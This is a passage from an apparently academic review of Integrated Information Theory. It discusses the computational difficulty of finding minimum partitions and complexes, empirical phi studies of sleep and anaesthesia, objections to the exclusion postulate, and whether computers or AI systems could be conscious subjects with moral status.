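Barrett and Mediano raised three objections to the 2014 version of IIT, all concerning its state space. The first is that the earth mover's distance requires a distance between states, and nothing in a system determines one. Suppose two units, each with values from 0 to 2, move from (0,0) to (1,2). The distance is 3 if one adds the differences, about 2.24 if one measures in a straight line, and 2 if one takes the larger difference. There is also no unique way to measure the distance between two probability distributions.

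Barrett and Mediano expected this problem to be harder to solve than the other two, but it is the one IIT 4.0 answers. The new difference measure needs no distance between states because it uses only the probabilities of one selected state before and after a cut. The measure is also derived from required properties, as mentioned earlier, which answers the point about probability distributions.

Barrett and Seth had met the second problem with voltages, whose possible values cannot all be given equal weight because their range is unlimited. Dividing the range into a finite number of levels would help, but someone would have to justify the levels and show that the result stays bounded as they become finer. In April 2026, Barrett and colleagues still considered it uncertain whether IIT's quantities stay bounded as the number of states rises. For the two copying units, the loss of 2 log₂ k grows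 without limit as k increases. For a finite set of binary micro units, the two-state condition and the 2026 ceiling together keep φs bounded at every grain, because a coarser grain has fewer units and therefore a lower limit. This argument does not cover a continuous quantity, which has no finite set of micro units.

The third problem, which Barrett and Seth had also raised, is that at many grains the system has memory, meaning its next state depends on earlier states as well as the current one. Barrett and Mediano's example is a random walk, a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step with equal probability. Suppose an observer records only whether the number is above zero. At the next step, a walk at 1 stays above zero half the time, and a walk at 2 or more always does. If the first M positive values are equally likely, the probability of staying above zero is 1 − 1/(2M). But the walk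 has no highest value, so the system does not determine M.

Assigning equal weights to the whole past does not always help, because the results may not converge as more of the past is included. Barrett and colleagues conclude that IIT's procedure is undefined for any system with memory at even one grain. This includes brains, whose dynamics researchers typically model as having memory.

*Intrinsic units* offers a partial answer that they do not discuss. Its procedure sets a larger unit to "on" by putting the unit's parts into every arrangement that counts as "on", equally often, and then observes what follows. If the micro units are finite in number and have no memory, this gives a definite transition table at every grain.

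However, that table may describe the system poorly when nobody intervenes. For example, three units that copy one another in a ring with very few errors can be treated as one larger unit whose state is that of unit 1. When the larger unit is set to "on", the other two units are in each of their four joint states equally often, so the larger unit is on at the next step half the time. The table therefore describes a random unit with a φs of zero. Without intervention, the same unit almost always repeats its state every three steps. Under IIT, one would look for a better mapping, but would still compare candidates by tables that omit this memory.

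## What it costs to find the minimum partition, and what has been computed

Even for a finite network without memory, where all of IIT's quantities are well defined, finding the complexes takes several nested searches. The size of each search grows exponentially or faster with the number of units. Exact calculations have therefore been limited to small networks, and researchers who study recordings have had to simplify the measure, the partitions or the units.

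### Four costs that multiply

The first difficulty is the size of the state space. A full table of transition probabilities has 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ entries for n binary units, which is about a million for ten units and about a trillion for 20. IIT's assumption that units are independent given the previous state reduces the figure for 20 units to about 21 million. But estimating these probabilities from a recording still requires observing each of about a million possible states many times.

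The second cost is the number of partitions. Toker and Sommer (2017), in *Information integration in large brain networks*, count 524,287 ways to cut 20 units in two and 536,870,911 ways to cut 30. With any number of parts, ten units already have 115,975 groupings. IIT 4.0 has even more partitions to check, because its cuts can be directional. Tanabe counted the distinct directional cuts for up to eight units:

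| Units | Two-part cuts | Groupings, including the undivided one | Directional cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 22 |
| 4 | 7 | 15 | 150 |
| 5 | 15 | 52 | 1,061 |
| 6 | 31 | 203 | 7,896 |
| 7 | 63 | 877 | 61,888 |
| 8 | 127 | 4,140 | 510,313 |

Third, the computation has to compare sets of units. A network of n units has 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, and each needs its own minimum partition. The 255 sets in an eight-unit network have almost 1.3 million directional cuts between them. Since φs depends on the current state, repeating the search for all 256 states brings the total to about 332 million cuts.

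The fourth computational demand is the search over grains. Eight units can form four pairs in 105 ways, and each pair can be mapped onto a larger two-state unit in 14 ways. That gives about 4 million descriptions, without counting larger groups or longer time steps, although IIT's conditions on units would rule out many of them. According to Barrett and colleagues, nobody has investigated how to search the grains of a real physical system.

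### What exact software can manage

PyPhi, the software toolbox for IIT, does these calculations exactly, but its published applications to recordings use few units. Onoda (2026), in *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep*, uses four and notes that earlier studies typically used four or five. Nemirovsky, Popiel and colleagues (2023), in *An implementation of integrated information theory in resting-state fMRI*, used five. They report that computing the 2014 measure Φ takes time proportional to n × 53ⁿ. Six units would therefore take more than 60 times as long as five, and ten units more than 800 million times as long. φs takes less time to compute because it doesn't require computing the structure inside the system, which is why the searches for complexes described earlier could reach eight units.

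Some shortcuts give the same answer as a full search. φs is zero unless every unit can influence every other, so checking the wiring can make the search for a partition unnecessary. When Tanabe ran a development version of PyPhi on networks that fail this check, it returned null results for the whole network. In very regular networks, a formula can replace the search. Tanabe's formula for noisy rings matched PyPhi to within rounding error for two to five units, and it holds for rings of any size.

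Other shortcuts change the results. Nemirovsky and colleagues tried a method that needs less computation, which considers each mechanism separately and skips the integration of the mechanisms with one another. It gave different results for several of the brain networks they studied.

### Submodularity and Queyranne's algorithm

A large number of cuts does not by itself make the best one hard to find. A search can skip most of them if the loss is submodular, which is a form of diminishing returns. Adding a unit to a small set must raise the value at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. Entropy has this property. If units A and B always show the same coin toss, adding B to an empty set raises the entropy by 1 bit, while adding B to a set that contains A raises it by 0. In symbols, f is submodular if, for any two sets S and T,

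f(S) + f(T) ≥ f(S ∪ T) + f(S ∩ T)

where S ∪ T contains the units in either set and S ∩ T contains the units in both. The mutual information between the two sides of a cut is also submodular. In addition, it is symmetric, because splitting off a set loses the same amount as splitting off everything else.

Queyranne's algorithm relies on both properties. Suppose four units, A to D, record the results of fair coin tosses. A and B have two tosses in common, B and C have one, and C and D have two. The loss from a cut is the number of tosses recorded on both sides of it. The first round of the algorithm goes as follows:

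1. Start with any unit, say A, and keep adding the unit most strongly tied to those already chosen. This gives the order A, B, C, D.
2. Split off the last unit, D, which loses 2 bits. Submodularity and symmetry guarantee that no cut separating C from D loses less.
3. Any better cut must therefore keep C and D together, so merge them into one unit and start again.

In the second round, the order is A, B, CD, and splitting off CD loses 1 bit. In the third round, splitting A from the rest loses 2 bits. Of the three cuts, the one between {A,B} and {C,D} loses the least, so it is the minimum partition.

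For four units, this takes more work than checking all seven two-part cuts. But for N units, it requires calculating only about N³/3 losses. For 50 units, that is 41,699 losses, compared with about 563 trillion two-part cuts.

Hidaka and Oizumi (2017) applied the algorithm to the mutual information between groups of signals in *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss*. It found the correct partition at every size they could check exhaustively, up to 16 units. For 40 units it took about a second, while they estimated that an exhaustive search would take 123 days. A dataset of 1,000 units took 2.7 hours. For N units, the number of steps rises from roughly N³ for two parts to N⁶ for three and N⁹ for four.

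The guarantee covers only submodular measures, and mutual information is a poor measure of influence because it includes every dependence between the parts, even any that comes from shared noise.

### Using the algorithm without the guarantee

In *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2017) tried Queyranne's algorithm on stochastic interaction and geometric integrated information (ΦG), neither of which is submodular. They considered only partitions into two parts, did not normalise the loss, and assumed Gaussian data.

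To compare the algorithm with exhaustive search, they generated networks of 14 units, each with 8,191 possible two-part cuts. With stochastic interaction, the algorithm found the best cut every time. With ΦG, it did so in all the randomly connected networks and in 97% of those made of two unconnected halves. In the other 3%, it chose the second- or third-best cut, so the loss was nearly right, but it split off a single unit instead of separating the two halves. Such an error barely affects the estimate of how integrated the network is, but it puts the boundary between the two systems in the wrong place.

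For larger networks, Kitazono and colleagues compared the algorithm with a slower random search. The two methods chose the same cut in every simulated network. These networks had 50 units when the measure was stochastic interaction and 20 when it was ΦG. With stochastic interaction, the methods also chose the same cut in 15 one-minute recordings of 64 signals from a monkey's brain. Curves fitted to the computing times imply that 100 units would take about three minutes with stochastic interaction and about two days with ΦG.

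### Normalised losses and spectral clustering

The algorithm does much worse if the loss is normalised. In the coin example, let S be {A,B} and T be {B,C}. Splitting off S loses 1 bit, T loses 4, their union {A,B,C} loses 2, and their overlap {B} loses 3. Since 1 + 4 = 2 + 3, the submodularity inequality holds. If each loss is divided by the smaller of the entropies of the two sides of the cut, the four values become 1/3, 1, 1 and 1, and the inequality fails because 1/3 + 1 is less than 1 + 1. Kitazono and colleagues note that even mutual information stops being submodular when it is normalised in this way.

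Toker and Sommer nevertheless normalised ΦG, to avoid cuts that split off a single unit. They used spectral clustering, a method that divides a graph into two groups of similar size with weak ties between them. Their graph came from the correlations between signals. They repeated the clustering while ignoring more and more of the weak correlations, calculated the normalised ΦG of each resulting cut, and kept the lowest. The table shows how often this method and Queyranne's algorithm found the same cut as an exhaustive search:

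| Data, 14 or 16 units | Spectral clustering | Queyranne's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated networks | 95 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| First monkey | 46 of 112 | 18 of 112 |
| Second monkey | 67 of 112 | 22 of 112 |

Kitazono and colleagues had also used recordings from the first of these monkeys, but without normalisation, and Queyranne's algorithm had found the minimum cut every time. The rule for comparing cuts of different sizes can therefore determine whether a fast search works, as well as which cut counts as the minimum.

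Toker and Sommer also simulated networks of 50 to 300 units made of two unconnected halves, so they knew where the best cut should be. At every size, the average normalised loss across the chosen cut was within 0.001 bits of the loss across the true cut. The chosen cut closely resembled the true one in 37 of 40 networks at 50 units, but in only 10 at 300 units. They suspect these networks had several cuts that lost almost no information.

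In recordings from 125 electrodes on each monkey's left cortex, spectral clustering separated sensory areas at the back from association areas at the front. An exhaustive search was infeasible, so Toker and Sommer ran a random search for ten days. In the first monkey, two of the six partitions it found had slightly lower losses than the spectral partition, but they resembled neither that partition nor each other. In the second monkey, the search found nothing better. The amount of integration seems easier to estimate than the position of the weakest cut.

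None of these methods carries over directly to φs, because IIT normalises the loss and allows one-way cuts, which make it asymmetric.

### Searching for complexes in recordings

Even with a fast method for finding cuts, a network of N units has 2ᴺ − 1 sets to compare. Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2020), in *Efficient search for informational cores in complex systems*, extended the fast search from partitions to complexes. If integration is measured with mutual information, most sets can be ruled out without searching for their weakest cuts. Suppose the weakest cut of a network divides it into L and R, and a smaller set has units on both sides. The same cut divides the smaller set, and it can't lose more information there than in the whole network. The smaller set is therefore no more integrated than the whole network, and only sets entirely inside L or R could be more integrated. Repeating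 the argument within L and R leaves at most 2N − 1 sets, or 199 for a network of 100 units. In the coin example, the weakest cut of the whole network loses 1 bit, while the weakest cuts of {A,B} and {C,D} lose 2 bits each, and these two sets are the complexes.

Mayama, Akita and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, ran a search of this kind on living neurons, using 27 experiments on 12 cultures grown on electrode chips. Two hidden on/off sources in a computer determined, with some randomness, which of 32 electrodes delivered a pulse. Each experiment had 100 sessions of 256 trials, and over time the neurons' responses to the two sources became more distinct.

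For each session, Mayama and colleagues calculated ΦR, the revised version of whole-minus-sum information, for every pair of electrodes whose responses favoured one source. They used these values as connection strengths in a graph, then repeatedly divided the graph at its weakest cut to identify the main complex. The complex's integration and size both rose at first and later fell. Integration had a correlation of 0.89 with a model's estimate of how far each stimulus changed the culture's "beliefs" about the sources. Its correlation with how accurately the culture inferred the sources was only 0.38, and was negative in 7 of the 27 experiments.

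A graph built from pairs can miss integration that involves more than two units. Suppose four units form a ring and each unit's next state is the XOR of the two units after it, so unit 1 depends on units 2 and 3. If all starting states are equally likely, no pair's present state gives any information about that pair's next state. Every connection in the graph would be zero, so the search would find no complex. Yet the whole network carries 3 bits from one step to the next and loses at least 1 bit under every cut.

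Onoda and Akama (2024), in *Exploring complex and integrated information during sleep*, looked for complexes in larger brain areas using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow. They found a complex in the frontoparietal network that stayed the same across tasks and broke up in the first stages of sleep. *Integrated information theory reveals the potential role of the posterior parietal cortex* (2025) describes a search for core complexes among 12 brain regions during classical conditioning. Exhaustive search is still feasible at that size because all subsets of the 12 regions have only 261,625 two-part cuts in total.

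Many studies measure integration without identifying a complex. *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* (2026) reports the average ΦR between pairs of brain regions in 15 humans, 5 macaques, 4 marmosets and 43 mice. The average fell under every anaesthetic tested except one combination of drugs in mice. This is good evidence that anaesthesia weakens integration between regions, but an average over all pairs cannot show which regions form one system.

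### Running IIT's own calculation on small models

Nemirovsky and colleagues applied the 2014 version of IIT to fMRI recordings from 17 volunteers while they were awake, mildly sedated, deeply sedated and recovering. They reduced each of 11 known brain networks to five regions and counted a region as on when its signal was above its own average. They estimated the transition probabilities from the recordings and averaged Φ over time.

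Φ fell during sedation and rose again during recovery in the frontoparietal and dorsal attention networks, which support planning and attention. Most other networks showed no consistent pattern. Φ was highest in a sensorimotor network, where it did not follow the level of awareness. The average correlation between regions, a much simpler measure, followed the level of awareness in 10 of the 11 networks. Nemirovsky and colleagues consider this a weakness of correlation, because they expect some networks to matter more to consciousness than others.

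The data also have problems. To obtain long enough recordings, Nemirovsky and colleagues joined those of 16 volunteers at a time, so any two of their 17 values for a network share 15 people. IIT requires the signals to be independent given the previous state, and they failed the test for this. When the order of the scans was shuffled, Φ dropped sharply but Φ* did not. Φ* can't exceed the information that one moment carries about the next, and shuffling should destroy nearly all of that, so either Φ* was already close to zero or the estimates were unreliable.

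Onoda applied the 2023 version of IIT to recordings of individual neurons from the visual cortex of 19 mice and the frontal cortex of 11 rats. In the mice, each of the four units was a layer of the cortex, which counted as on if any of its recorded neurons fired within a set time window. With a 50-millisecond window, Φ was lower in non-REM sleep than in waking. Grouping the neurons at random into four units gave a similar result, so the drop in Φ does not show that the layers are the right units.

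Neurons also fire less in non-REM sleep. When Onoda removed spikes at random to equalise the firing rates, the difference in Φ between waking and non-REM sleep was no longer significant in the mice. In the rats, Φ was still clearly lower in non-REM sleep than in REM sleep, but the difference between non-REM sleep and waking was of borderline significance.

The time window mattered even more in the rats. With windows shorter than 100 milliseconds, Φ was higher in non-REM sleep than in waking, and with windows of 200 to 300 milliseconds it was lower. Under IIT, the grain with the highest φs would settle this. But Onoda compared windows by Φ, and in waking Φ kept rising up to 300 milliseconds, the longest window tested. Onoda acknowledges that the limit of four units ruled out a systematic search for the physical basis of consciousness in larger groups of neurons.

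### Proxies and approximations

Barrett and colleagues object to calling measures like these approximations of Φ. In their view, one quantity approximates another only if both are well defined and one can put a limit on the difference between them. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's in this sense, because physicists can calculate how far a rocket's path would differ under the two theories. Gross domestic product is only a proxy for the standard of living, since no formula connects the two. Barrett and colleagues think no measure can approximate Φ for systems with memory, such as brains, because they consider Φ undefined for those systems.

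The proxy they rate most successful is the perturbational complexity index, which measures how varied the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is. The index is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in waking, and doctors have used it to assess patients with brain injuries. However, proxies of this kind reflect at most two of the six properties that IIT attributes to experience, and the results also fit weaker versions of IIT and arguably other theories.

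Mayama and colleagues accept the distinction and call their own measures proxies. Onoda draws the line elsewhere, between proxies and "formal" Φ, which includes the values that PyPhi calculates from coarse-grained recordings. These values do differ from proxies, because PyPhi applies IIT's full procedure and gives an exact answer for the table it receives. But that table describes a model of four or five units, leaves out the rest of the brain, and uses probabilities estimated by observation instead of intervention. Nobody has established how far the model's Φ could be from the tissue's, so the objection still applies.

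It does not apply in the same way to the fast search methods. The normalised ΦG of a set of signals is well defined, so a cut found by spectral clustering can approximate the best one, although how closely it does so has been tested only on small networks. A proxy may also be good enough for comparing sleep with waking, where it only has to change in the right direction. Locating a complex requires more, because the proxy must rank overlapping sets of neurons in the same order as φs would, and none of these studies tested that.

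## Whether the most integrated system is a real unit

Suppose that someone solved these practical problems and found the set of neurons with the highest φs in a brain. IIT would conclude that the set is a single conscious subject. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The set has a higher φs than every set that overlaps it.
2. Its units therefore work together as a whole.
3. The set is therefore one thing, and the sets that overlap it are not.
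4. This one thing is a subject of experience.

A set with a φs above zero works together as a whole almost by definition, because every cut weakens its power over itself. But this is also true of many sets that don't have the highest φs. In a three-unit example from *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, two of the units have a φs of 0.17 as a pair, and all three together have 0.13. The evidence for integration is only a little stronger for the pair than for the trio, yet IIT counts only the pair as a system.

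IIT's proponents fill this gap with the principle of maximal existence. They argue that if having the highest φs is the reason to count a set as one system, it is also the reason to discount the sets that overlap it. This assumes that only one of the overlapping sets can be a system. Biologists don't assume this when they treat a cell, an organ and an animal as units, each inside the next. Someone who uses φs only to measure how well a set holds together doesn't need the assumption either, and can report that both the pair and the trio are integrated. The case for exclusion therefore rests on what experience is like.

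### Does experience support exclusion?

According to the exclusion axiom, every experience is definite, with neither more nor less content than it has. Barrett and colleagues take this to mean that no second experience with more or less of the same content exists alongside it. They concede that this axiom, unlike IIT's others, is not obvious from introspection, but they consider it reasonable. The philosopher Tim Bayne had raised doubts about the whole axiomatic approach in 2018.

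Introspection reveals only one's own experience. Suppose a person sees a whole room, and some of the neurons that support this experience also support a smaller subject that sees only the left half. There would be two experiences, each with definite borders, and the person would notice nothing unusual.

Moon finds a similar gap between the axiom and the postulate based on it. IIT's proponents defended the 2014 version of the postulate by appealing to parsimony about causes. Moon replies that parsimony requires as few causes as possible, which need not mean exactly one, and offers a different argument. Suppose a mechanism contributes to Mary's visual experience through two causes at once, one producing red and the other blue. The same part of her visual field would then be both red and blue, which the axiom rules out. Moon argues that if the mechanism instead contributed to two separate experiences,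 they would blend because they share neurons, as in people who hear colours.

Moon makes this argument about mechanisms inside a system. To support exclusion between whole systems, it would have to show that two subjects can't share neurons without their experiences merging. Hearing colours doesn't show that, because a single person has both sensations. Sharing a part also doesn't always merge two systems, since two committees can share a member and still reach separate decisions.

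### A boundary that moves when a neighbour changes

A network of three units, A, B and C, shows what exclusion does when two candidates are nearly equal. A and C each copy B, and A does so correctly with probability 0.9. B comes on with probability 0.9 if A and C are both on, 0.5 if only one is, and 0.1 if neither is. All three units are now on.

Under the 2023 rules, the weakest cut in the pair {A,B} removes A's influence on B. The loss is smaller on the cause side, so that side determines the result:

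φs = 0.605 × log₂ (0.78 ÷ 0.58) = 0.259 ibits

If A was on one step ago, B comes on with probability 0.78, averaged over C's possible states. The cut lowers this to 0.58. The factor 0.605 is the probability that A and B were both on one step ago. The same formula applies to {B,C}, except that the first factor grows in proportion to how reliably C copies B.

| How reliably C copies B | φs of {A,B} | φs of {B,C} | φs of all three | The system |
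|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.259 | 0.256 | 0.161 | {A,B} |
| 0.90 | 0.259 | 0.259 | 0.161 | {A,B,C} |
| 0.91 | 0.259 | 0.262 | 0.161 | {B,C} |

A slight improvement in one connection moves B from one system to another. The 2026 ceiling on φs changes none of these values.

In the middle row, the two pairs tie for the highest φs, so neither counts. Under IIT, the next best set that has no equal counts instead. This is the trio, although both pairs inside it have a higher φs. The tie rule conflicts with the principle of maximal existence, because the set that exists is not the one that "exists the most".

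Ties have long been an objection to IIT. The philosopher Jonathan Simon argued in 2018 that two overlapping systems could have exactly the same Φ, in which case choosing the maximum would not prevent conscious systems from overlapping. Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, raised the same problem for grain. If a large part of the cortex and a few neurons in the primary visual area both had the highest value, IIT would provide no principled way to determine at which level the experience occurs. The 2023 rule prevents tied sets from both being systems, but it has the drawback just described.

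A defender can reply that exact ties hardly ever occur outside symmetrical models, since two probabilities in nature would almost never be exactly equal. That seems right, but the boundary in the example also moves without a tie, when C's reliability rises from 0.89 to 0.91. A defender could add that any theory with definite borders must have a tipping point somewhere. A living brain, however, may cross such points often. Barrett and colleagues expect the patches of matter that support consciousness to change constantly as the system's activity changes. IIT would then also need to explain why a person seems to remain the same subject from one moment to the next.

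### Exclusion and intrinsicality

When C becomes a better copier, A and B stop being a system, even though nothing changes in A, in B, or in their influence on each other. Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, considers this one of the most serious philosophical objections to IIT. A property is intrinsic if having it doesn't consist partly in how other things are. A person's height is intrinsic, but being the tallest person in the room is not, because someone taller can walk in. Consciousness seems to be intrinsic, since surroundings can affect it only by changing the brain, as when a lack of oxygen makes someone faint. But having the highest φs is not intrinsic, because it depends partly on the φs of other systems.

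Mørch's most realistic case is a split brain, in which damage to the bridge between the hemispheres is thought to leave two streams of consciousness. If the bridge healed, the Φ of the whole would at some point exceed that of each hemisphere, and the two streams would become one. Under IIT, this could happen through changes in the bridge alone.

In a more extreme case, ten brains are connected in a grid. The grid has a far lower Φ than any of the brains, but its Φ grows as more brains join. When perhaps the trillionth brain joins, the grid's Φ exceeds that of each brain, and all the brains lose their separate consciousness at once, including those too far away for the new connection to have affected them. Tononi told Mørch that noise in the connections would eventually stop the grid's Φ from growing. Mørch answers that a grid without noise seems possible in principle, and that the same thing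 could happen in practice to conscious units with a lower Φ than a brain.

The 2026 formula makes such a takeover harder. A grid without noise scores zero, and the limit on φs grows so slowly with size that the limit for a trillion brains is at most about 40 ibits above the limit for one. These results don't rule out a takeover, because nobody knows how close a brain comes to its own limit.

In *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, Blackmon (2021) objects that under IIT, one physical system can be conscious while an exact copy of it is not. Blackmon concludes that IIT must give up exclusion if consciousness is to be intrinsic.

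Barrett and colleagues reply that IIT's intrinsicality axiom means that consciousness doesn't depend on an outside observer's point of view, so matter outside a system can still affect whether the system is conscious. Mørch also avoids a contradiction, by reading the axiom as saying only that experience exists "for itself". But who is the tallest person in a room doesn't depend on an observer's point of view either, and that can change when someone walks in. The reply still leaves the odd consequence that a change outside a system can change whether the system is conscious.

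A better defence is that other theories have the same problem. Mørch argues that nearly every theory of consciousness must reject one of these claims:

- Consciousness is intrinsic.
- Conscious systems do not overlap.
- Consciousness consists of more fundamental properties.

Global workspace theory, for example, holds that a brain is conscious when it makes information available to many of its processes at once. If a workspace loses one neuron, the remainder is almost certainly still a workspace. Either the full workspace and the smaller one within it are separate conscious systems that share nearly all their neurons, or only the largest workspace is conscious, and being the largest is not an intrinsic property. Counting only the smallest workspace as conscious would avoid this, but then consciousness could not grow as a child's brain grows.

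Each possible solution has a drawback. If IIT dropped exclusion, a brain would overlap with a vast number of other conscious systems, some smaller and some extending beyond the body. Mørch adds that Φ itself is extrinsic in one sense, so dropping exclusion would not fully solve the problem. Mørch thinks IIT's best option may be to deny that consciousness consists of more fundamental properties. A high φs could then cause a subject, accompany it, or be related to it by some law, but it would no longer be what a subject is. IIT would therefore need a separate law of nature to support the last step of its reasoning.

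### Grids and expander graphs

Aaronson's 2014 objection also concerns that step. An expander graph is a network in which each unit has few connections but there is no weak place to cut. A large enough expander graph can have a higher Φ than a brain, even if it is simple and repetitive and has no apparent relation to thought. Aaronson took this as a reason to reject IIT.

Mørch reports that Tononi accepted this consequence, replying that expander graphs, and even simpler grids, can be highly conscious. He defended this partly by pointing out that the regions towards the back of the cortex, where IIT places human consciousness, contain large grid-like structures. But those regions also contain much that is not grid-like and receive signals from the rest of the brain, so they show only that a grid can be part of a conscious system.

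Barrett and colleagues try to reduce the problem for what they call "expander grids", flat grids in which each logic gate connects to its nearest neighbours. (This conflates two kinds of network that Mørch distinguishes.) A grid of inactive gates stays inactive, so the contents of its experience would never change. According to IIT, those contents would be an empty space, without objects or even a sense of time. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest describing consciousness by several quantities: average Φ, how much the contents vary over time, and how complex their structure is. An inactive grid would score high only on the first. This would lower the estimate of how much the grid experiences, but the grid would still be a subject, and they admit that attributing any consciousness to it may seem wrong.

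The 2026 formula goes further by giving a φs of zero to inactive gates that never fail. A weaker form of the objection still applies if the gates occasionally fail. Suppose a million gates each make an error about seven times in ten million steps. The whole grid then stays inactive at the next step with probability 1/2, which raises the upper limit on its φs to 1 ibit, so it could still count as one system.

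The example is less awkward for someone who uses φs only to find units, because a large grid whose every cut destroys some information may well be one thing. It seems absurd, though, to say that the grid has experiences. Griffith's two hemispheres that only copy each other raise the same kind of doubt about whether this sort of integration is enough for a single mind.

### A world tiled with minimal subjects

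If IIT applies to all matter, it implies that subjects exist in many places besides the brain. Barrett and colleagues describe space and time as tiled with conscious patches, so that every piece of matter belongs to exactly one patch. The borders shift as matter moves and interacts. Most patches have almost no experience, and IIT's proponents call them "ontological dust".

Critics have attacked IIT for this form of panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic property of matter and exists more or less everywhere. Barrett and colleagues answer that every account of consciousness looks implausible on close inspection. The standard materialist view, for instance, doesn't explain how matter without consciousness produces it. They also note that panpsychism is a conclusion of IIT rather than an assumption. This is a fair answer to the charge that IIT is uniquely strange, but it gives no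 reason to believe in the tiny subjects.

The formula also does not imply that systems cover everything without gaps. In the three-unit network, when A and B form a system, C is left alone. It has no influence on itself, so its φs is zero and it belongs to no system with any integration. Leaving no gaps requires every smallest piece of matter to have some influence on itself. Mørch points out that electrons and photons in isolation may have no Φ, and concludes that IIT does not imply complete panpsychism.

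For those who object to calling the minimal cases "conscious", Barrett and colleagues suggest calling them "proto-conscious" and keeping "conscious" for patches whose structure is complex enough to compare with a typical waking moment in an adult human. They think this could ease worries about giving moral rights to too many things. It would also make what counts as a subject depend on a complexity threshold that IIT doesn't supply.

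### Strong and weak IIT

One can keep much of the research without the claim about subjects. Barrett and colleagues distinguish strong from weak IIT, a distinction that Mediano and several others in the group first proposed in 2022. According to strong IIT, an experience is identical to the causal structure of a complex, in any physical system. Researchers who pursue weak IIT look for measures of information that help explain differences in consciousness in particular experiments, without claiming that the measures are consciousness or apply everywhere.

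The evidence from the perturbational complexity index fits both strong and weak IIT, so it gives no reason to prefer the strong form. Weak IIT also does not need exclusion. A researcher can measure integration in two overlapping networks and find that both measures fall during anaesthesia, without deciding which network is the subject. The objections about ties, duplicates and grids then do not count against weak IIT, but researchers can no longer use the measures to determine where one mind ends and another begins.

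Some experiments test claims of strong IIT without using φs. According to IIT, a silent neuron can contribute to an experience as long as it could have fired. Switching the neuron off so that it can't fire should therefore change the experience, even if its activity stays the same. The INTREPID consortium plans to test this. The results would be direct evidence about which neurons belong to the system, because in most other theories a neuron that does nothing doesn't matter. Barrett and colleagues caution that real neurons are never completely silent, so an experiment can only approximate the comparison.

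### Computers and moral status

Where the unit is located matters in practice if moral status depends on being a subject. Under IIT, the candidates are sets of physical components, not programs. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay and colleagues (2024) apply IIT to a simple stored-program computer that simulates another network. The computer behaves identically to the network, but it divides into many small complexes whatever program it runs. Under IIT, a computer could therefore reproduce everything a person does without there being one subject that corresponds to the person.

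This argument depends on exclusion and on the details of φs, and it doesn't show that silicon is the wrong material. Moon quotes IIT's proponents as saying that a mechanism that integrates information will be conscious "no matter whether it is organic or not". A chip with a different layout could therefore form a large complex. But under the 2026 formula, an ordinary chip described gate by gate would have a φs close to zero whatever its layout, because its gates almost never fail. Under weak IIT, none of this would show that a computer lacks experience.

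Anil Seth, Ned Block and Tononi reached a broader conclusion in *Nature* in 2026. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, quotes them as saying that "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious" and that people should not treat it as conscious. They rely partly on theories in which consciousness depends on what a system is made of or how it is built. Fleming does not discuss where a conscious unit would lie, but questions the link between consciousness and moral status, suggesting that moral status may rest on features of living things, such as their frailty and their need to keep themselves going. If so, finding the complexes in a computer would not settle how people should treat it.

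The question of the unit also arises for AI systems made of many cooperating parts. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) consider current neural networks unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture. They add that even a conscious system would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, and that the "swarm-like nature" of the most advanced systems makes this problem worse. A right has to belong to someone, and in a swarm the candidates include each running copy, the whole group and the hardware they share. Under IIT, only the hardware would be a candidate, and how it divides into units would not depend on where one copy ends and the next begins.
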